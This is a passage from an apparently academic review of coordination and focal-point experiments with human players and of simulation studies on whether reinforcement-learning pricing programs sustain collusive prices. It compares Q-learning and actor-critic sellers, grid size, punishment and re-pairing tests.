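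Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people are good at recognizing which kind of reasoning a problem calls for. However, the two cities had different questions, so the contrast can't be attributed to nationality alone. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Vincent Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, raises another objection. People may pick Paris because they like it, and liking may matter less when the aim is to match. If so, a free pick is a poor measure of what a level-1 player expects a partner to choose in the matching game. The survey recommends labels that differ in how much they stand out but that nobody likes or dislikes.

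### When people ignore the odd one out

Gneezy and Rottenstreich are less impressed by people's skill at finding focal points. They gave students in San Diego three cards to choose from, two with the names of American presidents and one with the name of a Chinese city. Students earned $5 if they chose the same card as their partner. Each student shuffled the cards first, so partners couldn't coordinate on a card's position. The city was always the odd one out, but the experimenters varied how famous the names were. Another group earned $5 if they agreed with their partner on which option was different from the others.

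| Options | Chose the city to match | Agreement rate | Chose the city as the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 0.47 | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 0.34 | 80% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 0.33 | 92% |

The agreement rates here are Gneezy and Rottenstreich's normalized index divided by three, the number of options. When every name was obscure, most students chose the odd one out. When the presidents were famous, students matched about as often as they would have by choosing at random, even though they could easily pick out the city when asked.

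Perhaps too few students noticed what set the city apart, as with the odd-grained block in Bacharach's theory. Asking people to find the different option draws their attention to categories, whereas famous names may draw it elsewhere. Whatever the reason, an option can be unique and easy to recognise as unique without working as a focal point. Having only three options did not guarantee success either. People agreed less often on dates in the 1994 experiment than on these cards, but still far more often than by chance, whereas agreement on two of the three sets of cards was no better than chance.

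### Small differences in payoff

In the experiments described so far, the players' interests coincided. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested coordination between players who both wanted to match but preferred different ways of doing so.

The experimenters first asked unpaid participants about two buildings in Chicago, the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Each participant imagined playing with a University of Chicago student, and each player would get $100 if they both went to the same building. In both roles, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so random pairs would match 82% of the time. The experimenters then raised the reward for matching at the Sears Tower to $101 for one player, and the reward for matching at the AT&T Building to $101 for the other. The matching rate implied by the answers fell to 52%.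 With $110 in place of $101, it was 50%.

In the paid version, students in a class chose between X and Y, with X intended to be the more salient label. The percentages of players in each role who chose X come from the survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, and the last column is calculated from them.

| If both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Matching rate |
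|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | $5.10 and $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | $6 and $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | $10 and $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs lowered the matching rate to well below that of a coin toss. Players earned about $1.90 on average. If they had all ignored the ten cents and chosen X, players in one role would have earned $5 and those in the other $5.10.

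The reason players failed to coordinate changed as the payoff difference grew. When the difference was ten cents, most players chose the option that paid their partner more, but when it was a dollar or more, most chose the option with the higher payoff for themselves. Level-k reasoning can explain this reversal if level-0 players are drawn slightly towards their own higher payoff, while selfishness or generosity alone can't.

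Suppose that 54% of the time, a level-0 player chooses the option that pays it more. In the ten-cent game, a level-1 player expects to earn 0.54 × $5 = $2.70 from its partner's preferred option and 0.46 × $5.10 = $2.35 from its own, so it chooses its partner's. The partner reasons the same way, so they fail to coordinate. In the one-dollar game, a level-1 player expects to earn 0.46 × $6 = $2.76 from its own preferred option, slightly more than the $2.70 from its partner's. Each player therefore chooses its own preferred option, and they again fail to coordinate.

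Team reasoning predicts that players would ignore a ten-cent difference in payoffs and follow the label. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) studied players' reasoning more directly by giving them an incentive to explain their decisions to others in their group. Team reasoning was important when payoffs were equal, but when payoffs were unequal, people often used level-k reasoning and failed to match. A small conflict of interest therefore seems to change how people reason about the problem, as well as which outcome they prefer.

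Schelling had asked a similar question, in which player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts were reversed if both chose tails. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 As and 15 Bs chose heads, so randomly paired players would match 58% of the time. That is better than Crawford and colleagues found, but the samples are too small to show how much people will sacrifice to follow a label.

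Labels can also influence people who would do better to ignore them. In Rubinstein and Tversky's hide-and-seek game, one player hides a prize in one of four places in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and the other looks in one of them. Among hiders, 37% chose the third place, apparently because it stood out least, and 46% of seekers looked there. Seekers found the prize 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if hiders chose at random. People can thus end up in the same place even when one is trying to avoid the other, because they have the same idea of what is inconspicuous.

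### Dividing objects instead of choosing labels

Conflicting interests weaken the effect of salience less in some bargaining experiments. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) gave pairs of players a stock of valuable objects and asked each player which ones to claim. If the claims overlapped, neither player earned anything. Some versions included cues that linked objects to players without affecting the payoffs. For example, if some objects lie nearer to one player, both may expect that player to claim them. Isoni and colleagues found that such cues worked as powerful focal points and raised the players' combined earnings.

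The difference may come from the form of the choice. Crawford and colleagues printed both players' payoffs next to X and Y, so each option was a complete division of the money and the inequality was obvious. In the bargaining game, players decide only what to claim for themselves, and both can use the rule "take what is near you" to decide.

The effect wasn't reliable in a later experiment. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people follow cues more readily when they can't see who is getting the better deal. Players were told only their own payoffs. They used this information even though it couldn't help them coordinate, and the cues had only small effects on their success. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025), players did claim nearby discs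 more often than distant ones, but those whom the layout favoured sometimes declined the advantage, which can also leave money unclaimed.

The players in all these games have a milder conflict than two competing shops do, because they disagree only about which equilibrium is better and neither gains by leaving one. The bargaining results are therefore more relevant to how sellers might divide customers or territories, provided each would lose by entering the other's share, than to how they might keep prices high.

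### Fewer options and price ceilings

Public goods experiments address the temptation to cheat more directly. In the usual set-up, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put in a common fund. The fund grows and everyone shares it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does better by keeping their tokens. Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, varied how many contribution amounts members could choose from and found that groups of four cooperated more when they had fewer options.

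The payoffs don't explain this result. Suppose each of four players has 20 tokens, and every token in the fund returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. A player who cheats while the others contribute everything does best by keeping all 20 and ends up with 44, whether players can contribute any whole number of tokens or only 0 or 20. Unlike a coarse price grid, a coarse set of contributions doesn't make the best way of cheating less profitable.

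Fewer options may help because they make behaviour easier to interpret. A contribution of 17 tokens could be a small betrayal or a cautious attempt to cooperate, whereas someone who chooses 0 over 20 is almost certainly refusing to cooperate. Rounding could also explain part of the effect. People who would like to contribute 12 tokens have to choose between 0 and 20, and if most choose 20, average contributions rise even though nobody has become more willing to cooperate.

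Later evidence is mixed. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas played in continuous time, people cooperated much less when they could choose from a continuous set of actions. But Gangadharan and Nikiforakis kept the same people together for a fixed number of rounds, and an experiment on more impersonal interaction found that people cooperated more when they had more flexible choices. One possible reason is that flexible choices let people who don't trust each other start with small contributions. Going from two options to many changes the spacing between options as well as their number, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of options.

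A price ceiling also changes the action space, by removing the highest prices and giving every seller the same prominent number to aim for. In *Collusion through Price Ceilings?*, Engelmann and Müller (2011) designed laboratory markets to make a focal-point effect likely, but did not find one. This result would be expected if the sellers' main difficulty is the temptation to undercut. Some economists have concluded that ceilings on credit-card interest rates did have a focal-point effect. Experimenters can run the same laboratory market with and without a ceiling, but their sellers have much less time to learn how rivals behave than sellers in real markets do.

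### What carries over to software

Experimenters can change one label or add ten cents to one payoff while keeping the rest of the game the same, so they can be fairly sure what caused any change in behaviour. Anyone with access to an AI agent can run the same tests on it. It is less certain that the agent will respond as people did.

A Q-learning seller that starts with an empty table can form conventions only from its payoffs, its settings and the history of play. It has no cultural knowledge to make Christmas Day or Grand Central Station stand out. It doesn't process the names of its actions either, so replacing X and Y with the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building wouldn't change what it learns. Language models learn from human writing, but Aharon and colleagues caution against assuming that the models share people's cultural and perceptual background.

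Most participants in matching experiments play with someone they haven't practised with, and often they play only once. Their success is therefore closer to success in cross-play than to the performance of sellers that have trained together for hundreds of thousands of rounds. However, the participants usually grew up in much the same culture, and often share a university. Pairs who are also socially close sometimes match more often than distant pairs when they can give any answer, but not when they choose from a fixed list.

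## Simulated sellers that choose from a list of prices

Much of what researchers know about simulated sellers comes from the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, in which two Q-learning programs choose from 15 prices. Programs in this market reliably arrive at high prices without being instructed to. Researchers disagree about what keeps the prices high, and it is unclear how much the short list of prices contributes.

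### The standard experiment

In each round, both sellers set their prices at the same time. A logit formula, which economists often use to model demand, gives the share of customers who buy from each seller:

share = e^((2 − own price)/0.25) / [e^((2 − own price)/0.25) + e^((2 − rival's price)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each sells to 36% of customers and earns 0.34. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.925 sells to 62% and earns 0.41. The programs receive only the prices and their own profits, not the formula.

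Each program's table starts out filled with the profits the program would earn if its rival picked prices at random forever. After t rounds, the program chooses its price at random with probability e^(−βt). In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so this probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 2% after a million and 0.03% after two million. Random play alone updates each entry about 20 times. A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues average the results of 1,000 sessions.

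The average profit gain was 85%. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, their prices cycled, usually every two rounds. The sellers therefore didn't have to match prices to find profitable combinations. The profit gain stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and β. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

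The range of the price list also affected the outcome. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list downwards to just below cost, the profit gain fell but stayed above 60%. Sellers never settle on such low prices, but they try them while exploring, and what they learn influences the prices they do settle on.

### From 7 prices to 25

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, varied the number of prices available to two simulated sellers that take turns setting them. The sellers have no costs and offer identical products, so the one with the lower price serves every customer. Prices run from 0 to 1, and a price of p attracts 1 − p customers. Each seller earns 0.125 per round at the monopoly price of 0.5. Each program responds only to its rival's current price, so with seven prices its table has 49 entries.

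The table below shows the results at the three grid sizes. The last column assumes each seller moves 250,000 times, half the 500,000 rounds in Klein's longest runs.

| Prices | Gap between prices | Outcome | Average updates per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.167 | equilibrium at a constant high price in 667 of 1,000 runs, 241 of them at the monopoly price | 5,100 |
| 13 | 0.083 | high profits, but strategies further from best replies | 1,500 |
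| 25 | 0.042 | high profits, price cycles and almost no equilibria | 400 |

When the sellers could choose from 25 prices, they undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. In theory, each seller should sometimes wait for the other to make the costly price increase, which requires some randomness. Q-learning programs that have stopped exploring always do the same thing in the same situation, so in each run the same seller always raised the price. Its rival avoided that cost and earned about as much as it would have at the monopoly price, or more.

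A smaller gap between prices makes undercutting more attractive in this market. If both sellers charge 0.5, a seller that cuts its price by one step earns 0.222 in that round with 7 prices and 0.248 with 25. Too little training is a less convincing explanation for the cycles, because even the largest table received about 400 updates per entry. Klein's experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a short list helps sellers hold a constant price. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark at all three sizes, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer list restores competition.

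Even with the short list, the sellers often failed to find the most profitable price. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda repeated the seven-price experiment and classified the outcomes of 1,000 runs. Sellers settled at 1/3 in 42% of runs, at the monopoly price of 1/2 in 25% and at 2/3 in 3%. Prices cycled in the remaining 30%. Two people might well choose 1/2 because it is both the middle of the list and the most profitable price to share. The programs more often settled at 1/3, where each earns 0.111 instead of 0.125.

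Siegieda also found that sellers with different programs could still coordinate on a price, but the price depended heavily on what the programs could remember. When one seller remembered its own last price as well as its rival's, 51% of runs ended at or near the monopoly price and only 5% in cycles. When one seller had no memory, the cycles disappeared, but 74% of runs ended at a price of 1/6, where profits are barely above the competitive benchmark.

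### Refining the grid in the standard market

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the largest test of grid size in the standard market, training 1,024 pairs of sellers for 2 million steps at each of four sizes.

| Prices | Tick size | Entries in each table | Average updates per entry | Collusion index (price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.039 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
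| 100 | 0.0055 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.0027 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Sellers with smaller ticks also get less practice per entry in this sweep, because the number of entries grows with the cube of the number of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would have had to train the sellers with 200 prices for about 4.7 billion steps to give them as much practice per entry as the sellers with 15.

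The results on the finest grids look like those of sellers that have learned very little. With 100 or 200 prices, almost every pair ended at the same average price. The standard deviation of the collusion index across pairs was below 0.003, compared with 0.13 for 15 prices. Under the demand formula, a seller that expects its rival to pick any price in the range at random earns the most by charging about 1.58, and if both sellers do so, the collusion index is 0.23. These pairs may have ended at the same price because each seller learned only how to respond to a rival that was still exploring. If so, their prices are weak evidence of either collusion or competition.

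Calvano and colleagues had already tried 50 and 100 prices, and their sellers did better. The profit gain with 100 prices was still 70%, which corresponds to an index of about 0.50 on the price scale if both sellers charge the same price. This is twice the index that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, also with 100 prices. Calvano and colleagues ran each session until the strategies stopped changing, while the later study stopped after a fixed time. At least part of the decline in the later study probably comes from stopping too soon.

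The earlier experiment has a similar confound. Calvano and colleagues left β unchanged, so their sellers explored no more with 100 prices than with 15. According to their formula, purely random play visits each entry about 20 times on average with 15 prices, but only 0.08 times with 100. The fall in the profit gain from 85% to 70% could therefore come from smaller ticks, less exploration or both. Calvano and colleagues point out that matching the original level of learning would require more experimentation.

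A grid can also raise prices by creating extra equilibria in the single-round game, but this effect is tiny in the standard market. Conjeaud and colleagues calculated that, on a grid of 20 prices, the most profitable of these equilibria had a profit gain of only 0.043. By the demand formula, that corresponds to a price of about 1.485, roughly one cent above the competitive price. On the 15-price grid, the highest profit gain from such an equilibrium is about 0.12. Both gains are far below the 0.85 that sellers with memory achieve, so most of the excess must come from how the programs learn or respond to each other.

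### Do the sellers punish price cuts?

Calvano and colleagues argue that the sellers learn to punish each other. Their main evidence is a test they ran after training. They forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both sellers follow their learned strategies again. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically responded by cutting its own price by 13%, to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

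Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this pattern in 1,024 pairs of sellers but doubt that it shows punishment. They switched learning off and forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response to price rises in this market. Discouraging undercutting would not require a seller to cut its price when its rival charges more.

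The return to high prices is also not, by itself, a sign of punishment. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must end up at a fixed pair or in a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers (89%), every starting point led to the same fixed pair or cycle, so prices in those markets return to their old level after any disturbance. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but sellers with tables of random values also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking 14 rounds on average compared with 5 for trained sellers.

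The audit's most important result is that most sellers could have earned more by changing strategy while their rival's stayed fixed. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already making a best reply, and switching to the best possible plan raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also confirmed that a single forced price cut usually loses money. It did so in 92% of pairs, with an average immediate gain of 0.035 and an average later loss of 0.208. But this test makes the seller return to its old strategy after one round, and that strategy may respond poorly to the price war that follows.

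On this view, the high prices persist because the sellers stopped exploring before they found a better strategy. The threat of a price war makes a crude price cut unprofitable, but it would not deter a seller that could predict its rival's response and plan around it.

Calvano and colleagues could reply that they had already reported prices returning to the same place from every starting point in 92% of their sessions, and that they saw this as a useful feature of the strategies. Random exploration keeps disrupting prices while the programs are learning, so a pair that could not recover would get stuck in a price war as soon as one seller experimented. They could also argue that a punishment strategy can respond to price rises. In repeated-game theory, players can respond to any departure from the expected path, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium.

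After a small forced price cut, both sellers typically cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues also argue that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot in this way. This suggests retaliation, but prices set from a lookup table need not return directly to their usual level. If little-used entries still reflect experience with a randomly exploring rival, programs using them will tend to choose prices near 1.58, well below the usual high price. Prices could then fall after any disturbance, even if the programs had not learned to retaliate.

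A better reply to the claim that high prices merely result from poor learning is that they largely disappear when sellers can't punish or have little reason to fear punishment. Calvano and colleagues found that sellers without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Sellers with memory also became much more competitive as they gave less weight to the future, with the profit gain falling to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. The theory of punishment predicts both results, which would be surprising if poor learning alone explained the high prices.

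But these comparisons also change the learning problem. Taking away a seller's memory reduces its table from 3,375 entries to 15, so it gets far more practice with each price. Changing the discount factor alters how much weight new profits have in the updates, which Calvano and colleagues note when explaining why the profit gain rises slightly when the discount factor is very low. The results fit the punishment account, but they don't rule out that sellers with simpler problems learn to compete more quickly.

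The two studies also seem to disagree about how close the sellers are to an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues report that about half of their sessions reached one and that sellers lost only 0.2% of their profit on average by not making a best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation allowed a seller to change only one price before returning to its learned strategy, whereas theirs allows it to change its whole plan. Differences in training also explain some of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until the strategies were stable, the gain from switching to the best plan fell from 17.5% to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

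### High prices without threats

Banchio and Mantegazza propose a mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling, that works even if sellers have no memory and so can't punish each other. Because both sellers learn from the same rounds, the errors in their estimates become correlated, and this can lead the sellers to raise their prices together.

Suppose the two rival shops, which can each charge a high or a low price, use programs that consider only immediate profits, and both are charging the low price. Each program has a stored value of 0.26 for the low price and 0.25 for the high one from earlier rounds.

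As each program keeps earning 0.22, its estimated value for the low price falls, while its estimate for the high price stays at 0.25 because it isn't using that price. Once the low price's estimate drops below 0.25, the program switches to the high price. If both switch at the same time, they each earn 0.34, so they tend to stay there. Later, one program tries the low price by chance, earns 0.37 and switches to it. The other program's profits fall, so it soon follows, and the cycle starts again. The programs coordinate because their estimates pass the same thresholds at about the same time, not because either intends to signal or retaliate.

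If this explanation is right, sellers should find it much harder to coordinate when they change their prices at different times. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this by having each seller update its price at random times and varying the probability that both updated together. Sellers without memory earned high profits when they updated together but were close to the competitive outcome when they updated independently. This is because a seller that raises its price alone earns very little (0.12 in the two-shop example) and has no reason to wait for its rival to catch up.

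Conjeaud and colleagues also had two sellers, each choosing between two prices, update together for 100,000 rounds and then independently. While updating together, the sellers alternated between periods of high and low prices. After the switch, their stored values fell and they charged the low price most of the time. This kind of coordination may be less common outside simulations, since shops in most real markets don't all change their prices at the same moment.

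Timing mattered less for sellers that could see their rival's current price. They kept charging high prices even when they never updated together. Sellers that could see only their rival's average price since their own last update did much worse when their updates were independent, and Conjeaud and colleagues found hardly any sign of punishment among them. Each setting had only ten runs, but the difference suggests that correlated errors do not fully explain high prices among sellers with memory, and that what a seller can observe about its rival also affects whether high prices last.

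Sellers with memory can also keep charging high prices because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen on any finite price grid. Suppose every entry in each seller's table starts at zero and, by chance, all sellers choose the same profitable price in every round of exploration. That price then has a positive value while the alternatives remain at zero, so the sellers keep charging it when exploration ends.

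The same argument works for a competitive price, so it shows that luck during exploration can determine the outcome. It doesn't show that high prices are likely, and the sequence of events in the proof may be very unlikely. But it does show that high prices can last without the sellers ever punishing each other. Some economists call high prices "spurious" collusion if they persist because sellers have failed to find a profitable price cut, and "genuine" collusion if sellers sustain them through reward and punishment.

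More exploration should eventually correct such mistakes, but this can take a very long time. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study sellers without memory in markets where the cheaper seller takes all the customers. They prove that sellers who never stop exploring, but explore very rarely, will spend almost all their time at the competitive outcome in the long run. In simulations, however, the time needed to reach that outcome grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose.

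The delay arises because exploration lets sellers discover profitable price cuts but also makes some unprofitable low prices look better than they are. A seller that switches to one of these prices soon earns less than it had estimated and may go back to a higher price. When Xu and Zhao prevented at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices, the sellers reached the competitive outcome within a manageable time.

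Higher prices among sellers with a high discount factor don't alone show that punishment sustains those prices. Calvano and colleagues found that such sellers charged more, as the theory of punishment predicts, but Xu and Zhao found that a higher discount factor makes high prices last longer even among sellers that can't punish.

### Changing partners

In all these experiments, the sellers had learned together. Calvano and colleagues also took sellers that had finished training and paired them with new partners from other sessions. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, even though all the sellers had used the same algorithm and settings.

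The sellers in this test could still learn, and their profits soon began to recover. They settled into new strategies in less than a tenth of the time the original training took, although profits stayed somewhat below their earlier level. Recovery took tens of thousands of rounds, and 30,000 rounds would last about three weeks if sellers changed their prices once a minute. A firm that had trained its program in private would therefore earn much lower profits when it first met a real competitor, but this period need not be long in a market where prices change quickly.

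In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired sellers from different training runs and switched learning off first, so that the sellers could use only what they had already learned. The sellers chose from 20 prices, and the training runs differed in either their random numbers or the features of the market. In both cases the sellers failed to sustain high prices, and when the markets were nearly identical they behaved much as they would in a competitive single-round equilibrium. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a program learns the behavior of one particular rival instead of a strategy that works more widely.

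Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reported that the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 in a later version of this test, which used 2,000 new pairings on the usual 15-price grid. Average prices were below the competitive level in 7.4% of the new pairs. If both sellers charged the price that corresponds to an index of 0.134, their profit gain would be about 22%, close to the 20% that Calvano and colleagues observed. The two studies therefore give similar estimates of how much coordination sellers lose when they first meet.

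Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether the new partners failed because they had learned to charge different prices, such as 1.70 and 1.85. Among sellers whose original pairs had converged to the same price, the index still fell to 0.138. Each seller had learned to respond to other prices alongside a different partner, so once prices moved away from the shared level, the sellers' strategies didn't reliably bring them back. A focal price, one that stands out to both sellers, might give them a common target, but it would not solve this problem.

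Programs with less information about their rivals coordinated better with new rivals. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller remember only its own last price, high prices could survive a change of rival in some of the markets they tested. Such a seller can't learn detailed responses to a particular rival's prices, so it relies on simpler patterns that are more likely to suit other rivals too. Firms that trained their programs separately could benefit from choosing the same restricted design. However, a seller that can't see its rival's price also can't respond directly to a price cut, so these high prices are unlikely to depend on the kind of punishment that Calvano and colleagues describe.

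## Simulated sellers that choose any price in a range

A firm that gives its pricing software a list of prices has to decide how long the list should be. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes pricing software for the retailer Alibaba, explains that the software is imprecise if the list is too short and leaves most prices untried if it is too long. One solution is an actor-critic program that outputs an exact price. Simulations with such programs help to show whether the high prices of Q-learning sellers depend on having a list.

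### What a continuous price changes

Unlike a Q-learning seller, an actor-critic seller learns something about nearby prices from every round. Its critic can therefore estimate whether a slightly higher or lower price would bring more profit, and the actor moves its average price in that direction.

A continuous price range also allows small price cuts, which removes the extra equilibrium at 1.505 on the 15-price grid. If both sellers charge 1.505, the demand formula implies that a seller not limited to the grid could earn about 0.14% more by cutting its price to 1.487.

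Treating one price as special also becomes harder, because a seller that draws its prices from a bell curve will almost never match its rival exactly. The mismatch matters little in the standard market, where a one-cent difference moves about one customer in a hundred.

### Faster learning, smaller profits

In the standard market, Frick tested two sellers that used soft actor-critic, a method that lets a seller experiment less when one price looks clearly best. The sellers saw both prices from the last round and maximised their average profit per round, with no discount factor. Frick argues that discounting makes little sense when rounds are short, since a factor of 0.99 per half-hour gives profit a year away a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷.

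Frick ran 100 simulations with different random numbers. Profits first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 rounds, the profit gain ranged from 10% to 60%, with a mean of about 30%. Q-learning sellers need around a million rounds to settle. If a round lasts an hour, a million rounds take more than a century and 50,000 take almost six years.

The sellers learned faster partly because they reused their experience, so continuous prices don't fully explain their speed. After each round, they retrained on 128 rounds drawn at random from a store of past ones, for a total of about 6.4 million replayed observations over the simulation.

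The sellers' prices were also much lower than those of Q-learning sellers. If both sellers charge the same price, a profit gain of 30% corresponds to a price of about 1.56 and a gain of 60% to about 1.66, compared with a monopoly price of 1.925. The average gain of 30% is below Frick's benchmark of 40% for uniform pricing. Frick doesn't explain how the benchmark was calculated. If both sellers picked prices uniformly at random from the whole allowed range, their profit gain would be about 52% under the demand formula. The average gain is therefore weak evidence that the sellers had learned to coordinate.

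The sellers' responses to price cuts would be better evidence. Frick switched learning off, let the sellers settle, and then forced one of them, for a single round, to charge the most profitable price given its rival's last price. The price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the 200 tests, compared with more than 95% of cases in a similar test by Calvano and colleagues.

Even the 36% overstates how often punishment was responsible. The share was 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, because a seller at the competitive price has nothing to gain by changing it. It fell to 29% after 30,000 rounds and then rose to 36%. Frick links the rise to learned punishments, but the 95% confidence intervals for the 29% and the 36% overlap (23–36% and 30–43%).

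Frick also points out that profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. This is weak evidence that the sellers were almost in equilibrium, because the measure averages the gain over 100 rounds. If both sellers charge 1.56, the best cut raises profit by about 0.95% in the round of the cut. Even if the rival never reacted, the measure would show a gain of only about 0.01%. Gains this small therefore can't be used to tell whether a seller punishes weakly or not at all.

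Some pairs did learn something that looks like punishment. In the simulations that passed the test, the rival responded to the cut by lowering its own price, and both sellers then gradually raised their prices again. Of the one-round price cuts that were unprofitable, 83% were still unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five rounds. In one pair that Frick mapped in detail, prices returned to their high level after a small cut but settled near the competitive price after a large one.

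A footnote in the same article reports a very different result for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another method that can output continuous prices. PPO learns only from rounds played with its current strategy, whereas soft actor-critic also reuses earlier rounds. PPO sellers passed a profit gain of 80% in about 5,000 rounds, but they did so by charging high prices whatever their rival did. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, argue that such prices don't count as collusion, which requires strategies that at least depend on what happened earlier.

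### When theory predicts competitive prices

Under some conditions, sellers with continuous prices are certain to end up at the competitive price. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, study players who repeatedly take a small step in the direction that seems to raise their current payoff. Their main condition, called variational stability, concerns the slope of each player's payoff, meaning how fast it rises as the player's own action increases. For two sellers with competitive price p*, the condition is

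slope₁ × (p₁ − p*) + slope₂ × (p₂ − p*) < 0

at every pair of prices except the equilibrium itself. In other words, the sellers' incentives must point towards the equilibrium when added together, even if one seller's incentive points away from it.

Suppose one seller in the standard market charges 1.60 and the other charges 1.925. The first would gain by raising its price, and its slope is 0.154. The second would gain by cutting its price, and its slope is −0.373. The sum is

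0.154 × 0.127 − 0.373 × 0.452 = −0.149,

so the second seller's incentive outweighs the first's. The demand formula gives a negative sum throughout the standard price range.

Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that the players then converge to the equilibrium with probability one. The players' estimates of the slopes can be noisy, as long as the errors average to zero and have limited variance. The slopes must also change smoothly with the actions, and the steps must shrink at a suitable rate. In the standard market, two sellers that learned this way would both end up charging 1.473.

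Frick's sellers break several of these assumptions. They try to raise long-run profit instead of current profit, and their prices depend on what both sellers charged in the last round. They estimate the slope of their profit using a critic that is still learning, instead of observing it directly. The critic trains on stored rounds, including old ones in which the rival behaved differently, and the store is large enough to hold every round of a 50,000-round simulation. The learning rates also stay constant. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the high prices Frick found, but it shows that continuous prices alone can't explain them.

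Limiting sellers to a list of prices can't explain high prices by itself either. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, prove a similar result for sellers that choose from a list and don't remember their rivals' prices. The theorem covers mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose a price once its average past profit is clearly lower than another's. In symmetric markets, including the logit market, these sellers converge to a single-round equilibrium or a price next to one.

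Bichler and colleagues also simulated algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover, giving each seller 21 prices and 250,000 rounds. Most of them ended close to the competitive price. The main exception was the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. Two UCB sellers often reached high prices, though the results varied a lot between runs. Earlier work they discuss suggests that the high prices arise because UCB sellers can end up trying the same prices at the same time. This would result from using the same algorithm, since the sellers have no way to punish each other.

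### What the sellers can observe

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) includes memory, which the theorem of Mertikopoulos and Zhou leaves out. The firms are actor-critic learners that can each produce any quantity in a range, and their total output determines the price. Each firm keeps one quantity for each of a small number of states and gradually moves that quantity towards its best reply, taking future profits into account.

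Possnig proves that these firms can settle at an equilibrium if it is stable, meaning that their best replies bring them back to it after a small disturbance. They have no chance of settling at an unstable equilibrium, because their own experiments keep pushing them away from it. Both results also apply to the competitive equilibrium.

Whether the competitive equilibrium is stable depends partly on what the state records. In the simplest two-state design, the state records only whether the last price was above or below some cutoff. Possnig shows that the competitive equilibrium is then stable whenever it would be stable for firms without memory.

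In another design, a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged. Firms can use this rule to collude by producing little in state A and a lot in state B. If the price is low in state A, a firm may have produced too much, so both move to state B, where their high output lowers the price as a punishment. A low price in state B suggests that both firms have carried out the punishment, and they return to state A.

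With two states, the competitive equilibrium is unstable if

|r + d| > 1.

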